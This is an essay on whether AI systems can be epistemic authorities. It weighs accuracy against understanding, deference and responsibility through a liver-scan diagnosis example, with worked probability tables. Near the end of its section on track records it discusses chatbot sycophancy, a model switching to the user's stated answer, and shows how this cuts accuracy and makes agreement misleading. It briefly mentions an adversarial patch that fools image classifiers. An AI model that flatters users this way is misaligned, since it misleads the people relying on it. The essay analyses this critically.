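# The epistemic authority of AI systems, and the separation of capacity from responsibility and human judgment

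## What it means to take a machine's word, and to answer for an act

An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than you to judge a subject that you have special reason to believe what it says. Most people treat their doctor as one. AI systems now answer many factual questions more accurately than the people who consult them, and philosophers disagree about whether this makes the systems epistemic authorities. A second dispute concerns responsibility. A system's capacity is what it can reliably do when asked, whoever asks and for whatever purpose. We can therefore know a system's capacity without knowing what the people who build and use it intend, or what they must answer for.

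Suppose a doctor sees a spot on a CT scan of a patient's liver and judges it harmless, but a diagnostic system marks it as probable cancer. On past scans of this kind, the system was right nine times in ten and the doctor eight times in ten. A biopsy would probably show which is right, but it carries a small risk of serious bleeding, while waiting would give a tumour time to grow. Someone has to decide what to do, and someone will have to explain the decision to the patient if it turns out badly.

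Such cases raise four questions that discussions often conflate: whether the system is likely to be right, whether the doctor should believe it, who may decide about the biopsy, and who answers for the result. Answering one may not settle the others. The doctor may accept that the system is usually right but doubt it in this case because she knows something about the patient that the scan does not show. The patient may refuse the biopsy even if everyone in the room believes the system. A hospital may owe an explanation for a death that nobody could have foreseen.

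Nine in ten is the system's accuracy over all scans, including the easy ones on which the doctor agrees with it, so it is the wrong figure to use when they disagree. Suppose the doctor is right on eight scans in ten and the two make their mistakes independently. Then in a hundred scans, the system alone is right on 18 (0.9 × 0.2 × 100) and the doctor alone is right on 8 (0.1 × 0.8 × 100). The system is therefore right in 18 of their 26 disagreements, or 69 percent. If their mistakes overlap more, the figure rises, reaching 100 percent if the doctor misses everything the system misses. If they never miss the same scan, it falls to 67 percent. In all these cases, the system is more likely than the doctor to be right when they disagree.

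Disagreements like this one already change patients' care. In *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (2026), doctors working with an AI system found 51 liver lesions that earlier readings had overlooked, 15 of them malignant, and radiologists amended 37 reports. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of those lesions a second human reader would have caught.

The best AI systems of autumn 2026 are much more capable than the statistical formulas that psychologists have compared with expert judgment since the 1950s. *RADAR*, a paper that Alibaba's research institute and a Chinese university hospital published in *Science* in September, describes a model trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations. In a test reported by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (*首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》*, 2026), the model and 26 radiologists judged scans of the same 300 patients. The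 model's average performance beat 23 of the radiologists, and the three who did slightly better were all senior. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports a prostate MRI model with an area under the curve of 89 percent in external validation. This is roughly the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patient with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it, not the share of diagnoses it gets right. Outside medicine, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models solved two open problems in black-hole physics and put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

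### Authority and expertise

*Epistemic Authority* (Christoph Jäger, 2022) defines a source as an epistemic authority for a person when that person correctly believes the source is much better placed than they are to obtain some epistemic good, such as true belief, knowledge or understanding, in a particular domain at a particular time.

Each of those letters matters for the doctor. A system like RADAR could be an authority for a junior radiologist but not for the three seniors who outscored it. Its domain might be livers on contrast-enhanced CT, and not include whether this patient would want surgery. The time matters because a software update or a new scanner can change the system's accuracy. Jäger illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which a doctor whose advice has always been sound one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should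 then stop treating that doctor as an authority. The good matters because a system may lead the doctor to a true diagnosis without improving her understanding of the case.

The phrase "believes, correctly" combines two conditions, that the person believes the source is superior and that it actually is. Some philosophers require only the belief, which makes a charlatan an authority for anyone he deceives. Others require only the superiority, so a system can be an authority for a doctor who has never seen its record. Jäger calls this second kind a de facto authority and prefers to require both conditions. He also requires a substantial gap, so a source that is right 80 percent of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. The ten-point gap between the system and the doctor seems large enough, though Jäger sets no threshold and lets the required gap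 vary with the stakes.

An authority need not be an expert. Jäger follows Alvin Goldman in holding that an expert has a very substantial number of true beliefs about a domain, and more true beliefs and fewer false ones than most people. Expertise therefore depends on how someone compares with the wider community, while authority depends on how they compare with the person relying on them. A grandmother can be her grandchild's authority on how fish breathe without knowing much about fish. The fullest version of Jäger's definition also requires an authority to be able and prepared to serve the other person's epistemic goals, so an expert who cannot or will not help anyone else find answers does not qualify.

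Jäger is writing about people. He allows that we also speak of theories, traditions and instruments as having authority, but suggests that this authority is secondary because people made them. Much of the later dispute is about whether the same holds for a system that outperforms its makers. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, considers it unsettled whether and why people are justified in basing beliefs on AI outputs at all, but thinks it fair to say that AlphaFold 2's record of predicting protein shapes justifies believing its next prediction.

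### Testimony, trust and deference

In testimony, a speaker tells someone that something is so and thereby vouches for it. Views differ on what this vouching involves. On one view, the speaker's assertion is simply evidence, like a thermometer reading. On the other, which Jäger calls interpersonal, the speaker invites you to take their word for it. This relieves you of the burden of checking, and you may refer anyone who challenges your belief back to the speaker. A colleague who tells a doctor "that's a tumour" does something like this. An AI system's output can also be evidence of a tumour, but it is much less clear that the doctor can refer a challenger back to the system.

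To rely on something is to count on it to work, as one counts on a lift. Trust, on many accounts, also involves holding someone answerable if they fail you. Alvarado argues in *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2023) that if we trust AI systems at all, we should trust them only as sources of knowledge, not as we trust other people, and leaves open whether they deserve even that.

Deference is believing or doing something because a source says so, not because you have judged the reasons yourself. Jäger retells a story from the logician Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had calculated that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and said 5,500 feet was enough. He gave no reason and took off, and Bocheński followed. Philosophers disagree about what should happen to the trainee's own calculation. On the preemption view,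 which Zagzebski defends, the authority's word replaces your own reasons. On the total evidence view, the authority's word is one strong reason that you weigh with all the others.

This could decide the doctor's case. Suppose older scans show the same spot, unchanged for ten years. If she preempts, she may still remember those scans, but she no longer bases her belief on them. If she weighs all the evidence, they count against the system's reading, perhaps heavily if the system never had access to them.

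A doctor could more easily judge whether the system had missed something if she could see how it reached its result, but often she cannot. A system is opaque when people cannot follow its route from input to output, and Beisbart notes that even computer scientists struggle to explain why AI applications produce particular outputs. RADAR gives doctors some help. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), it produces a heat map that marks the suspicious area on the doctor's screen, though the map does not show why the area is suspicious. Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the hospital that helped build RADAR, wants doctors to judge first, have the AI check, and then compare, and to ask why whenever the AI finds something they missed. If the system is opaque, the doctor will often have to answer that question herself.

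Alex John London pointed out that clinicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, which suggests that opacity may not matter if a system is accurate. Alvarado replies that how much can be left unexplained depends on who is talking to whom. A patient may accept an unexplained remedy, but a doctor who consults a radiologist expects more than "these things tend to go together". This fairly describes what colleagues expect from each other, but it does not show that an unexplained reading is less likely to be true. The stronger worry about opacity is that the doctor cannot tell whether the system responded to the lesion or to some quirk of the scanner, and so cannot tell whether its track record applies to this case.

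### Control, knowledge and being answerable

To be morally responsible for an act is to be a fit target of praise or blame for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions for this, both of which go back to Aristotle's discussion of voluntary action in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition is that the act was up to the person and not forced on them. The knowledge condition is that they knew, or at least should have known, what they were doing.

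Control and knowledge both come in degrees, and an AI system can weaken either. The doctor formally has full control if she may overrule the system, but she has less in practice if the hospital demands a written justification each time or gives her two minutes per scan. Ignoring a warning that nobody had tested the system on patients like this one may be enough to meet the knowledge condition, even if she did not know that the system was wrong about this liver. The company that built the system controlled its design and knew its average error rate, but knew nothing about the patient. If an AI system causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

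Two related ideas, accountability and liability, do not require blame. Accountability is an obligation to explain an outcome to others and bear the consequences. A hospital director can be accountable for a mistake made by staff the director has never met. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or suffer a penalty, and the law can impose it on a company that did nothing morally wrong.

The right to decide is also separate. It is the standing to make a decision that binds others, and someone can have it without being the person most likely to decide correctly. Often, though, the same person has both the right and the knowledge. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who has the power to give orders because of what she knows about fires. But she also had to be appointed, because knowing more about fires than anyone else in the street would not have been enough to give her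 that power.

### Two early refusals

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed by how readily its users took it to be intelligent. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not be given some tasks even if they could do them. In the central passage, quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but "they ought not be given such tasks". They might even reach correct decisions in some cases, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being ...". The website Just Tech summarizes the book's underlying contrast as one between deciding, which is computation that people can program, and choosing, which comes from judgment.

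John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and took it to claim that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He claimed instead that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs. The two men disagreed most sharply over psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that treatment by a computer would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects.

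That last claim is a prediction about patients, which Weizenbaum offered as a belief, without evidence. He also wavers on whether the prohibition is permanent. The phrase "always and necessarily" rules computers out for good, yet a few lines later he bases the prohibition on the fact that we do not *now* have ways of making computers wise, which leaves room for a later change of mind. McCarthy was right if only the result counts. But if a court sentence or a diagnosis owes some of its worth to how someone reached it, better performance by computers cannot answer Weizenbaum's argument about the bases of their decisions.

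The other refusal is a single page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. It begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. The post's author later said that the page came from internal training in 1979 and that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and could not find it. The story is plausible, because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived, but the date and source rest on one person's word, so writers who cite an "IBM training manual" are claiming more than anyone has established. Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, also calls the slogan "hard to definitively track down".

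Andy Masley replies to this argument in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, where he contends that we hold computers to far higher standards than people, monitor them more closely and correct them more invasively. He imagines a company that learns a few of its employees have given dreadful advice and announces that it will kill all 20 million of them and hire better ones, which is more or less how a developer treats a faulty model. Computers do escape social punishment, but Masley sees that as only a means to better behaviour. He has a point about preventing future mistakes, but the patient with the undiagnosed tumour may also want an explanation and compensation for the mistake already made, and withdrawing the model provides neither.

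The slogan's conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. But a manager who hands a decision to a computer can still answer for having done so. A California statute in force since January 2026, which the law firm Baker Botts discusses alongside the IBM page, bars defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

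## The case that strong performance makes a system an authority

The usual philosophical definition of an epistemic authority excludes the doctor's diagnostic system, no matter how often it is right. Under this definition, an authority must know things and tell people about them. Knowing requires beliefs, and telling requires an intention to inform. Most philosophers doubt that current AI systems have either. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that philosophers should change the definition.

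### Authority without belief

Hauswald compares people who consult large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to novices who consult an expert. Both know less than the source, cannot follow how it reached its answer and often accept the answer anyway. Yet LLMs seem to lack the beliefs that the usual definition of an epistemic authority requires. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, lists the responses that Hauswald considers: deny that LLMs are authorities, credit them with beliefs, or revise the definition. Hauswald chooses to revise the definition.

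According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald bases his argument on what people do when they defer. He finds that they defer to some sources that have no beliefs, and to others that never tell them anything. If a beginner watches an experienced forager walk past a mushroom and concludes that it is poisonous, she is deferring to the forager even though the forager has said nothing. For Hauswald, deferring to a source means treating facts about it as strong enough indicators of truth for you to adopt the belief they suggest. With an LLM, the relevant facts are its outputs, which can serve as indicators if they track the truth reliably.

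On this account, the system that marks spots on the liver can be an authority if the spots it marks are usually cancer. It need not believe that they are cancer or intend to tell the doctor so. Hauswald has in mind both LLMs and other AI systems, so a program that outputs a single probability could qualify as readily as a chatbot that explains itself. Whether a system qualifies depends on how reliable it is on the subject, and a chatbot could be an authority on drug interactions but not on tax law.

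Bell objects that this definition is too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so they would be epistemic authorities, and authority would amount to no more than reliability. Ordinary usage supports Bell. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people do not usually treat calculators, maps or clocks as authorities in the same sense as doctors. But the objection is mostly about the word "authority", because anyone who wants to know a tree's age should believe the rings, whatever we call them. Hauswald's allies can also exclude trees by adding a condition. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts Jäger's fullest definition, which requires an authority to be able and prepared to help. A chatbot can help with thousands of different questions and a tree with very few, although the word "prepared" does not fit software well.

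Defenders of the older definition argue that AI systems cannot be authorities because they lack beliefs. Lange reasons in the opposite direction, starting from the claim that some systems already serve as authorities. Lange finds this so plausible that the older definition must be wrong, but the argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that claim.

Bell suggests avoiding the quarrel over the definition by reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness, except where the differences between them affect the question. For example, Alvin Goldman advised laypeople choosing between two experts who disagree to look at the experts' track records, whether other experts agree with them, and signs of bias or self-interest. These matter because they help show which expert is more likely to be right. Bell argues that they do so in the same way for an AI system, and that its lack of beliefs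 makes no difference here. On this view, a doctor can have excellent reason to believe the system even if "authority" is the wrong name for it. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, likewise hold that the comparison with experts aims only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

Mizrahi rejects the whole proposal, on the grounds that LLMs are "bullshit machines" and cannot answer for what they produce. The title of Hauswald's reply, which the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective published, gives the gist of his response: *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

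### Reliability in place of transparency

Hauswald's definition makes reliability central, but the doctor cannot see how her system gets from scan to diagnosis. It might seem that she must know this before she can justifiably believe the result. Under the philosopher Paul Humphreys' strict definition of opacity, which Schmidt and Blatt quote, a process is opaque to her unless she knows every epistemically relevant element of it, and nearly all advanced software is too complex for that.

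Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, answered this worry for computer simulations with a view they call computational reliabilism. It derives from Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing it is there because eyesight is reliable, even though she knows nothing about optics. Likewise, a scientist may justifiably believe the result of a reliable simulation even if nobody can trace how the simulation produced it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to algorithms in general, with an emphasis on machine learning. He contrasts it with transparency-based approaches, in which people look for the justification inside the algorithm, in its functions and variables.

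Since nobody can observe reliability directly, Durán and Formanek name four indicators of it. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program correctly carries out the intended calculation and that its results match the world. For the liver system, validation would compare its diagnoses with biopsy results. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether the results hold when conditions change, such as when a different scanner is used. The third is the system's history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the fourth is the knowledge of the experts who build and assess it. Durán's later work adds formal methods, performance metrics and the research cultures in which people develop and maintain an algorithm.

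These indicators are not equally strong for modern AI. Climate modellers write down equations that other scientists can criticize, and verification can show whether the program solves them. Nobody writes down the rules by which a trained neural network recognizes a tumour, so there is less to verify. The case for relying on the network therefore has to rest mostly on validation and past use, which are both forms of track record.

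Humphreys raised a difficulty for all views of this kind. Suppose a face-recognition system almost always identifies the right suspect but then makes one grotesque mistake. One error in many thousands barely changes its accuracy, yet it might be reason enough to stop calling the system reliable. A reliabilist can answer that reliability is a rate, and that every human expert makes mistakes too. Whether this answer works depends on the mistake. If a doctor's system marks a coat button as a tumour, she learns something about what it responds to, and may reasonably expect more such errors than the old test results suggested.

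### Replacing your own reasons

If the doctor knows the system is reliable, what should she do with her own opinion? The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption to explain political authority. Two people who cannot settle a dispute take it to an arbitrator, who hears both sides and decides. If the loser then weighs the decision against the arguments he made at the hearing, he has misunderstood arbitration. The decision should replace those arguments, because the arbitrator has already taken them into account. Raz held that such authority is normally legitimate when people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by judging for themselves.

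Linda Zagzebski extended this from action to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, I am justified in letting someone's belief preempt my own reasons if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Jäger reports Benjamin McMyler's point that believing an authority requires trusting them for the truth, whereas you can obey an official without trusting that the order is right. A doctor could order the biopsy because hospital policy requires her to follow the system, and still think the spot harmless, but she would have to change her mind if the system's verdict preempted her own reasons for belief.

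The main argument for preemption is the track-record argument, which Lange applies to AI before going on to reject preemption. For the doctor, it runs as follows:

1. She wants to be right as often as possible about whether spots are cancer.
2. The system is right more often than she is, and she has good reason to believe this.
3. If she adopts its answer every time, she will be right as often as it is.
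4. If she sometimes sticks to her own answer, she will be right less often than that.
5. So she should adopt its answer every time, and her own reasons should play no part.

Some numbers make this easier to assess. Suppose the question is simply whether the spot is cancer, yes or no. This time let the doctor be right 70 percent of the time and the system 90 percent, and let their errors be independent. A hundred scans then divide like this:

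| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 scans. Only the system is right on 27 of these and only the doctor on 7, so the system is right in 79 percent of their disagreements. If the doctor always defers, she gets 90 scans right, and if she never defers, she gets 70. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she gets the 63 on which both are right plus, on average, half of the 27 and half of the 7, for a total of 80. Compromising in this way therefore lowers her score from the system's towards her own.

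As in the earlier example, the system is right in most disagreements, however much their errors overlap. But the result depends heavily on the word "random". Step 4 holds if the doctor cannot tell which disagreements she is right about. To improve on 90, she must be right more than half the times she overrules the system, although she is right in only 21 percent of disagreements overall. This is difficult but possible. If she overrules it on six scans and is right on four of them, she ends up with 92.

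The numbers also don't show that she should forget her own opinion once she has adopted the system's answer. If she does, she will presumably be 90 percent confident in that answer every time. But the system is right in only 79 percent of the cases where she disagrees with it, and the difference could matter when she is deciding whether a biopsy is worth the risk. Critics of preemption emphasize both points.

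Preemption still allows the doctor to reject some claims. Thomas Grundmann, one of its defenders, allows laypeople to reject an outrageous claim on grounds that need no expertise in the subject. In Jäger's summary, these grounds are that other authorities disagree, that the authority has made a logical mistake, or that the claim implies something about another field that is known to be false. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a similarly limited version, on which one may rationally disagree with an authority only in a narrow range of cases.

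Lange thinks preemption looks even more attractive for AI than for human experts. In narrow domains, some systems do not get tired, lack certain human biases, and improve much faster than a person can. For example, a hospital can install a better model overnight, without waiting the years a radiologist may need to become noticeably better.

### Formulas against clinicians

Evidence that something without beliefs can match or outdo trained professionals is much older than today's AI. In a study published in 1943, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting new students' grades at the University of Minnesota. Counsellors made predictions after interviewing the students and seeing their test scores and other records. A clerk put only two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score, into a formula. The formula did at least as well as the counsellors.

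Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, collected such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found 16 to 20, depending on how strictly one counted, covering outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better.

Later, bigger reviews mostly confirmed this. William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, analysed 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found mechanical prediction about 10 percent more accurate on average than clinical prediction. The formula was clearly more accurate in just under half of the studies, the two were roughly equal in about as many, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in only a few. The clinicians' experience made little difference. Stefanía Ægisdóttir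 and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, found statistical methods about 13 percent more accurate than mental-health practitioners.

Meehl's defenders count the ties in the formula's favour too, because a formula costs almost nothing to apply. But the studies compared only how well formulas and clinicians combined information into a prediction. People had usually gathered that information, and often a clinician had rated the patient's symptoms on the scale that the formula used. Clinicians also mostly made their predictions separately from the formula, so the studies provide little evidence about what happens when a clinician sees the formula's answer and may overrule it, which is the doctor's situation. The formulas were also typically short enough to read, so nobody had to decide whether to trust an opaque one.

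This research does support step 2 of the track-record argument. Experience and sincere belief do not guarantee better predictions, and professionals who are sure their judgment adds something have often been wrong about that.

### Laypeople and experts

So far the person deferring has been an expert, but most people who ask an AI system a medical question are not, and their alternative is often to take a human expert's word. In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI will weaken what he calls experts' intellectual market power. Experts have this power when their audience cannot easily check their claims, much as a firm has market power when customers cannot easily compare its products with its competitors'. Experts can use it to gain attention and status that their work does not deserve.

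Page's example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 in 2020. His first study was not randomized, and its final analysis left out several treated patients who had done badly. Another study, of 80 treated patients, had no control group. The first paper was eventually retracted. Raoult nevertheless continued to appeal to his status, telling critics in a television debate in June 2026, "I'm not you; I'm a doctor and a scientist." Few viewers could have assessed his studies themselves. When Page asked ChatGPT a neutral question about the drug, it gave a clear answer in plain English that drew on the scientific debate.

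The argument requires only that ChatGPT be better than a layperson at identifying which experts to believe, a much lower standard than exceeding Raoult's knowledge of infectious disease. Lange adds that AI systems work without the social and economic pressures that give human experts conflicts of interest.

The Raoult case is a weak test, though, because researchers had settled the question of hydroxychloroquine years before Page asked about it in 2026, and the chatbot needed only to report their findings. In March 2020, when people had to decide whether to believe Raoult, a chatbot would have had much less to report. Lange's point about conflicts of interest also needs qualifying, because the company that trains a chatbot has products to sell and governments to placate, even if the chatbot itself has no career to protect.

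Page also concedes that LLMs tend to lean economically left and culturally liberal, partly because educated professionals wrote so much of their training text. Chatbots may therefore share some of the experts' blind spots, which would make them least useful as a check when most experts make the same mistake. When two chatbots disagree, laypeople must still decide which one to trust, as they do with experts. Even so, someone who can question several systems at length, for very little money, is better placed than someone who can only watch a confident professor on television.

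### When the track record applies

The doctor can follow the track-record argument's advice only if she knows that the system is more reliable than she is, which can be hard to establish in medicine. Hospitals usually have biopsy results only for patients whose doctors were worried enough to order a biopsy, so a test based on biopsies leaves out most of the spots that everyone thought harmless. If the testers instead treat radiologists' opinions as the correct answers, the system cannot score better than those radiologists, even when it is right and they are wrong.

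AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and Beisbart notes that a high fraction of the predictions compared with data were highly accurate. But Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that most of the predictions remain untested and that scientists take them at face value in further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. This is reasonable if the untested proteins resemble the tested ones, but riskier for a protein unlike any that researchers have checked.

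The record must also hold for the kind of case at hand. Suppose one patient in ten has cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, and the system is right on 54 percent of their scans and 94 percent of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent, and a doctor couldn't tell from that figure alone that the system does worse on patients with cirrhosis. If she is right 70 percent of the time with both groups, she should defer to the system on most patients and trust herself on those with cirrhosis, which would make her right nearly 92 percent of the time.

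Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we know that he has just broken his leg. Meehl used this example to show that we should overrule a formula when we know a decisive fact that no formula includes. He also warned that clinicians find such exceptions too often. A scan from ten years ago that shows the same spot, unchanged, is a good candidate for an exception, but a vague feeling that the patient looks healthy probably is not.

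Finally, the source must not tailor its answers to please the person asking. Chatbots, unlike thermometers, tend to do this, and Bell lists this sycophancy among the features that affect whether we may rely on them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) points out that research on deference to AI has mostly studied users, not how models behave when users push back.

Suppose the doctor is using a chatbot with the same 90 percent accuracy. She types in her own diagnosis before she asks, and the chatbot switches to her answer in a random half of the cases in which it would have disagreed. Its accuracy drops to 80 percent, the same as if she had overruled it at random in half of their disagreements. Agreement between them also becomes weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. When the two judge independently and agree, they are right 95 percent of the time (63 scans out of 66).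 With the sycophantic chatbot, they agree on 83 scans in a hundred but are right on only 80 percent of those, so the doctor would feel better supported despite having less reason to. She could prevent this by leaving her diagnosis out of the question, though that would not help if the chatbot had been trained in a way that made it favour reassuring answers in general.

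## The case that AI systems are instruments and not authorities

A thermometer measures fever better than a nurse's hand, but nobody calls it an authority on fever. Many philosophers see AI systems the same way. They can accept that a diagnostic system is right more often than the doctor, and that she should often act on its output, but still deny that she should believe it in the way she would believe an eminent colleague. Their reasons are that AI systems lack understanding, that nobody can be held responsible for the results, that language models are indifferent to truth, and that machines cannot give testimony. These claims are separate, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

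### Accuracy without understanding

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) reject the view that people are obliged to rely on an AI system once it is accurate enough. They draw on virtue epistemology, which assesses beliefs by the intellectual abilities and character of those who hold them. On their account, an expert must understand the subject and use intellectual abilities to reach answers. AI systems do neither, so they are not experts, however accurate they are.

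On most accounts, understanding a subject means grasping how its facts depend on one another. A radiologist who understands liver scans can explain what makes a spot suspicious and how her diagnosis would change if the patient had once had hepatitis. She may also recognize a case her training did not prepare her for. A system that outputs a single probability does none of these things.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is roughly calculation, which computers do superbly. Judgment, in his sense, requires someone who is committed to getting the world right and who answers for how well their thoughts fit it. If a hospital files one patient's scan under another's name, a diagnostic system will read it as accurately as any other scan. A doctor takes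 the scan to be of a particular person, so if she remembers that surgeons removed that patient's spleen last year and sees a spleen in the image, she may realize that she is looking at someone else.

The best reply separates expertise from authority. Jäger's definition of authority does not require understanding, so a system could be the doctor's authority on whether spots are cancer without improving her understanding of livers. We already treat some people this way. For example, a farmer has good reason to believe professional chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex very accurately, even though they reportedly cannot say how they do it.

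The premise that AI systems lack understanding is still easy to defend for an image classifier, but it has become harder to defend for language models that solve open problems in physics and explain their solutions when asked. Ferrario and his co-authors argue well against calling the liver system an expert, but they do not show that the doctor should give its reading any less weight on an ordinary scan. The example of the missing spleen is mainly an argument for having a doctor review the system's reading before anyone acts on it.

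They themselves propose that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. This fits the patient's situation quite well, since the patient relies on the doctor and her equipment together. It is less useful to the doctor, because when she and the system disagree, the hybrid has two opinions about the spot and she still has to work out which to adopt.

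### Nobody to answer for the result

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) begins with how scientists depend on each other. A biologist who uses a colleague's statistical analysis often lacks the training to check it. Many philosophers of science hold what Koskinen calls the necessary trust view, that such dependence is acceptable only between people who trust each other and have good grounds to. Peer review, shared procedures and careful records supply those grounds. Trust here means more than reliance because, as the philosopher Annette Baier pointed out, only someone you trust can betray you.

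Ordinary instruments fit this picture. Few researchers who use an MRI scanner could explain every part of it, but its designers can, and the researchers trust them, much as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. Koskinen argues that neural networks break the arrangement. Their opacity is what Humphreys called essential, meaning that no human being could ever overcome it, so there is no designer whose full understanding anyone could trust. The argument can be set out in five steps:

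1. Scientists may depend on work they cannot check only if someone they have good grounds to trust takes responsibility for it.
2. An AI system cannot take responsibility.
3. A person can take full responsibility for an instrument only if they fully understand how it works.
4. Nobody fully understands a large neural network.
5. So scientists who depend on such a network have nobody suitable to trust.

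Koskinen concludes that philosophers lack a satisfactory account of AI-based science, not that scientists should stop using AI. She does not object to researchers taking hypotheses from an opaque system and testing them by other means, but she worries about using the system's output to justify a claim, particularly where the work involves value judgments. For example, anyone who sorts scans into "suspicious" and "harmless" must decide how many needless biopsies to accept to avoid missing one tumour. A scientist who adopts a colleague's classification trusts that colleague to have made such decisions acceptably, but nobody can inspect every choice that training has built into a network.

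Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful printed patch that leads image classifiers to label almost any scene a toaster. Koskinen notes that scientists would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss an equally serious error that looked less absurd. The difficulty of noticing such errors is also a problem for the idea that a person and an instrument can form a single hybrid agent. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if the person is in a position to respond when something goes wrong, and a user of an opaque classifier often is not. Andy Clark drops that condition because we do not monitor our own memories either. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life, and that historians do not accept recollections as evidence without question.

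Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes the third step. He argues that people can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably and follows accepted procedures. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, although they cannot follow what goes on in the child's brain. Researchers do not fully understand their own minds either, so by Koskinen's standard no scientist could take responsibility for their own conclusions. Peters also worries that the standard would let developers use opacity as an excuse whenever their products failed.

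The toddler example supports less than Peters needs it to. Parents pay for a window their child breaks, but nobody assumes they vouch for the truth of what the child says. Koskinen made much the same distinction in her rejoinder, which Peters quotes. She wrote that developers are morally and sometimes legally responsible for making tools for which they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility".

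The comparison with researchers' minds is a more serious challenge. Koskinen answers that a scientist's justification is public, so colleagues can check it whatever went on in the scientist's head. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters asks what this public justification contains. He imagines a neuroradiologist who justifies a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on the scan and citing her training on thousands of patients and her excellent record. Developers can offer a counterpart to each. Software can highlight the features that most influenced an output, and developers can test the highlighting by masking those features to see whether the system's performance drops. Koskinen objects that these explanations are reconstructed after the fact and may be wrong about what the system did. Peters replies that the radiologist may also be wrong about how she reached her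 diagnosis.

He is right about that, but other doctors can see the plaques, whether or not they caused her diagnosis. The liver system's heat map can serve the same purpose if it leads the doctor to something she recognizes as a sign of cancer. If it marks tissue that looks normal to every radiologist, she has only the system's track record to go on. Koskinen's difference between people and machines therefore holds for findings that people cannot confirm by looking, which are also where a better-than-human system would be most useful.

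Peters adds that scientists can often avoid the problem by choosing a simpler, transparent model that performs as well. But the evidence he cites covers data with meaningful, structured features, such as a table of blood results. A CT scan consists of millions of brightness values, so the advice may not help a radiologist much.

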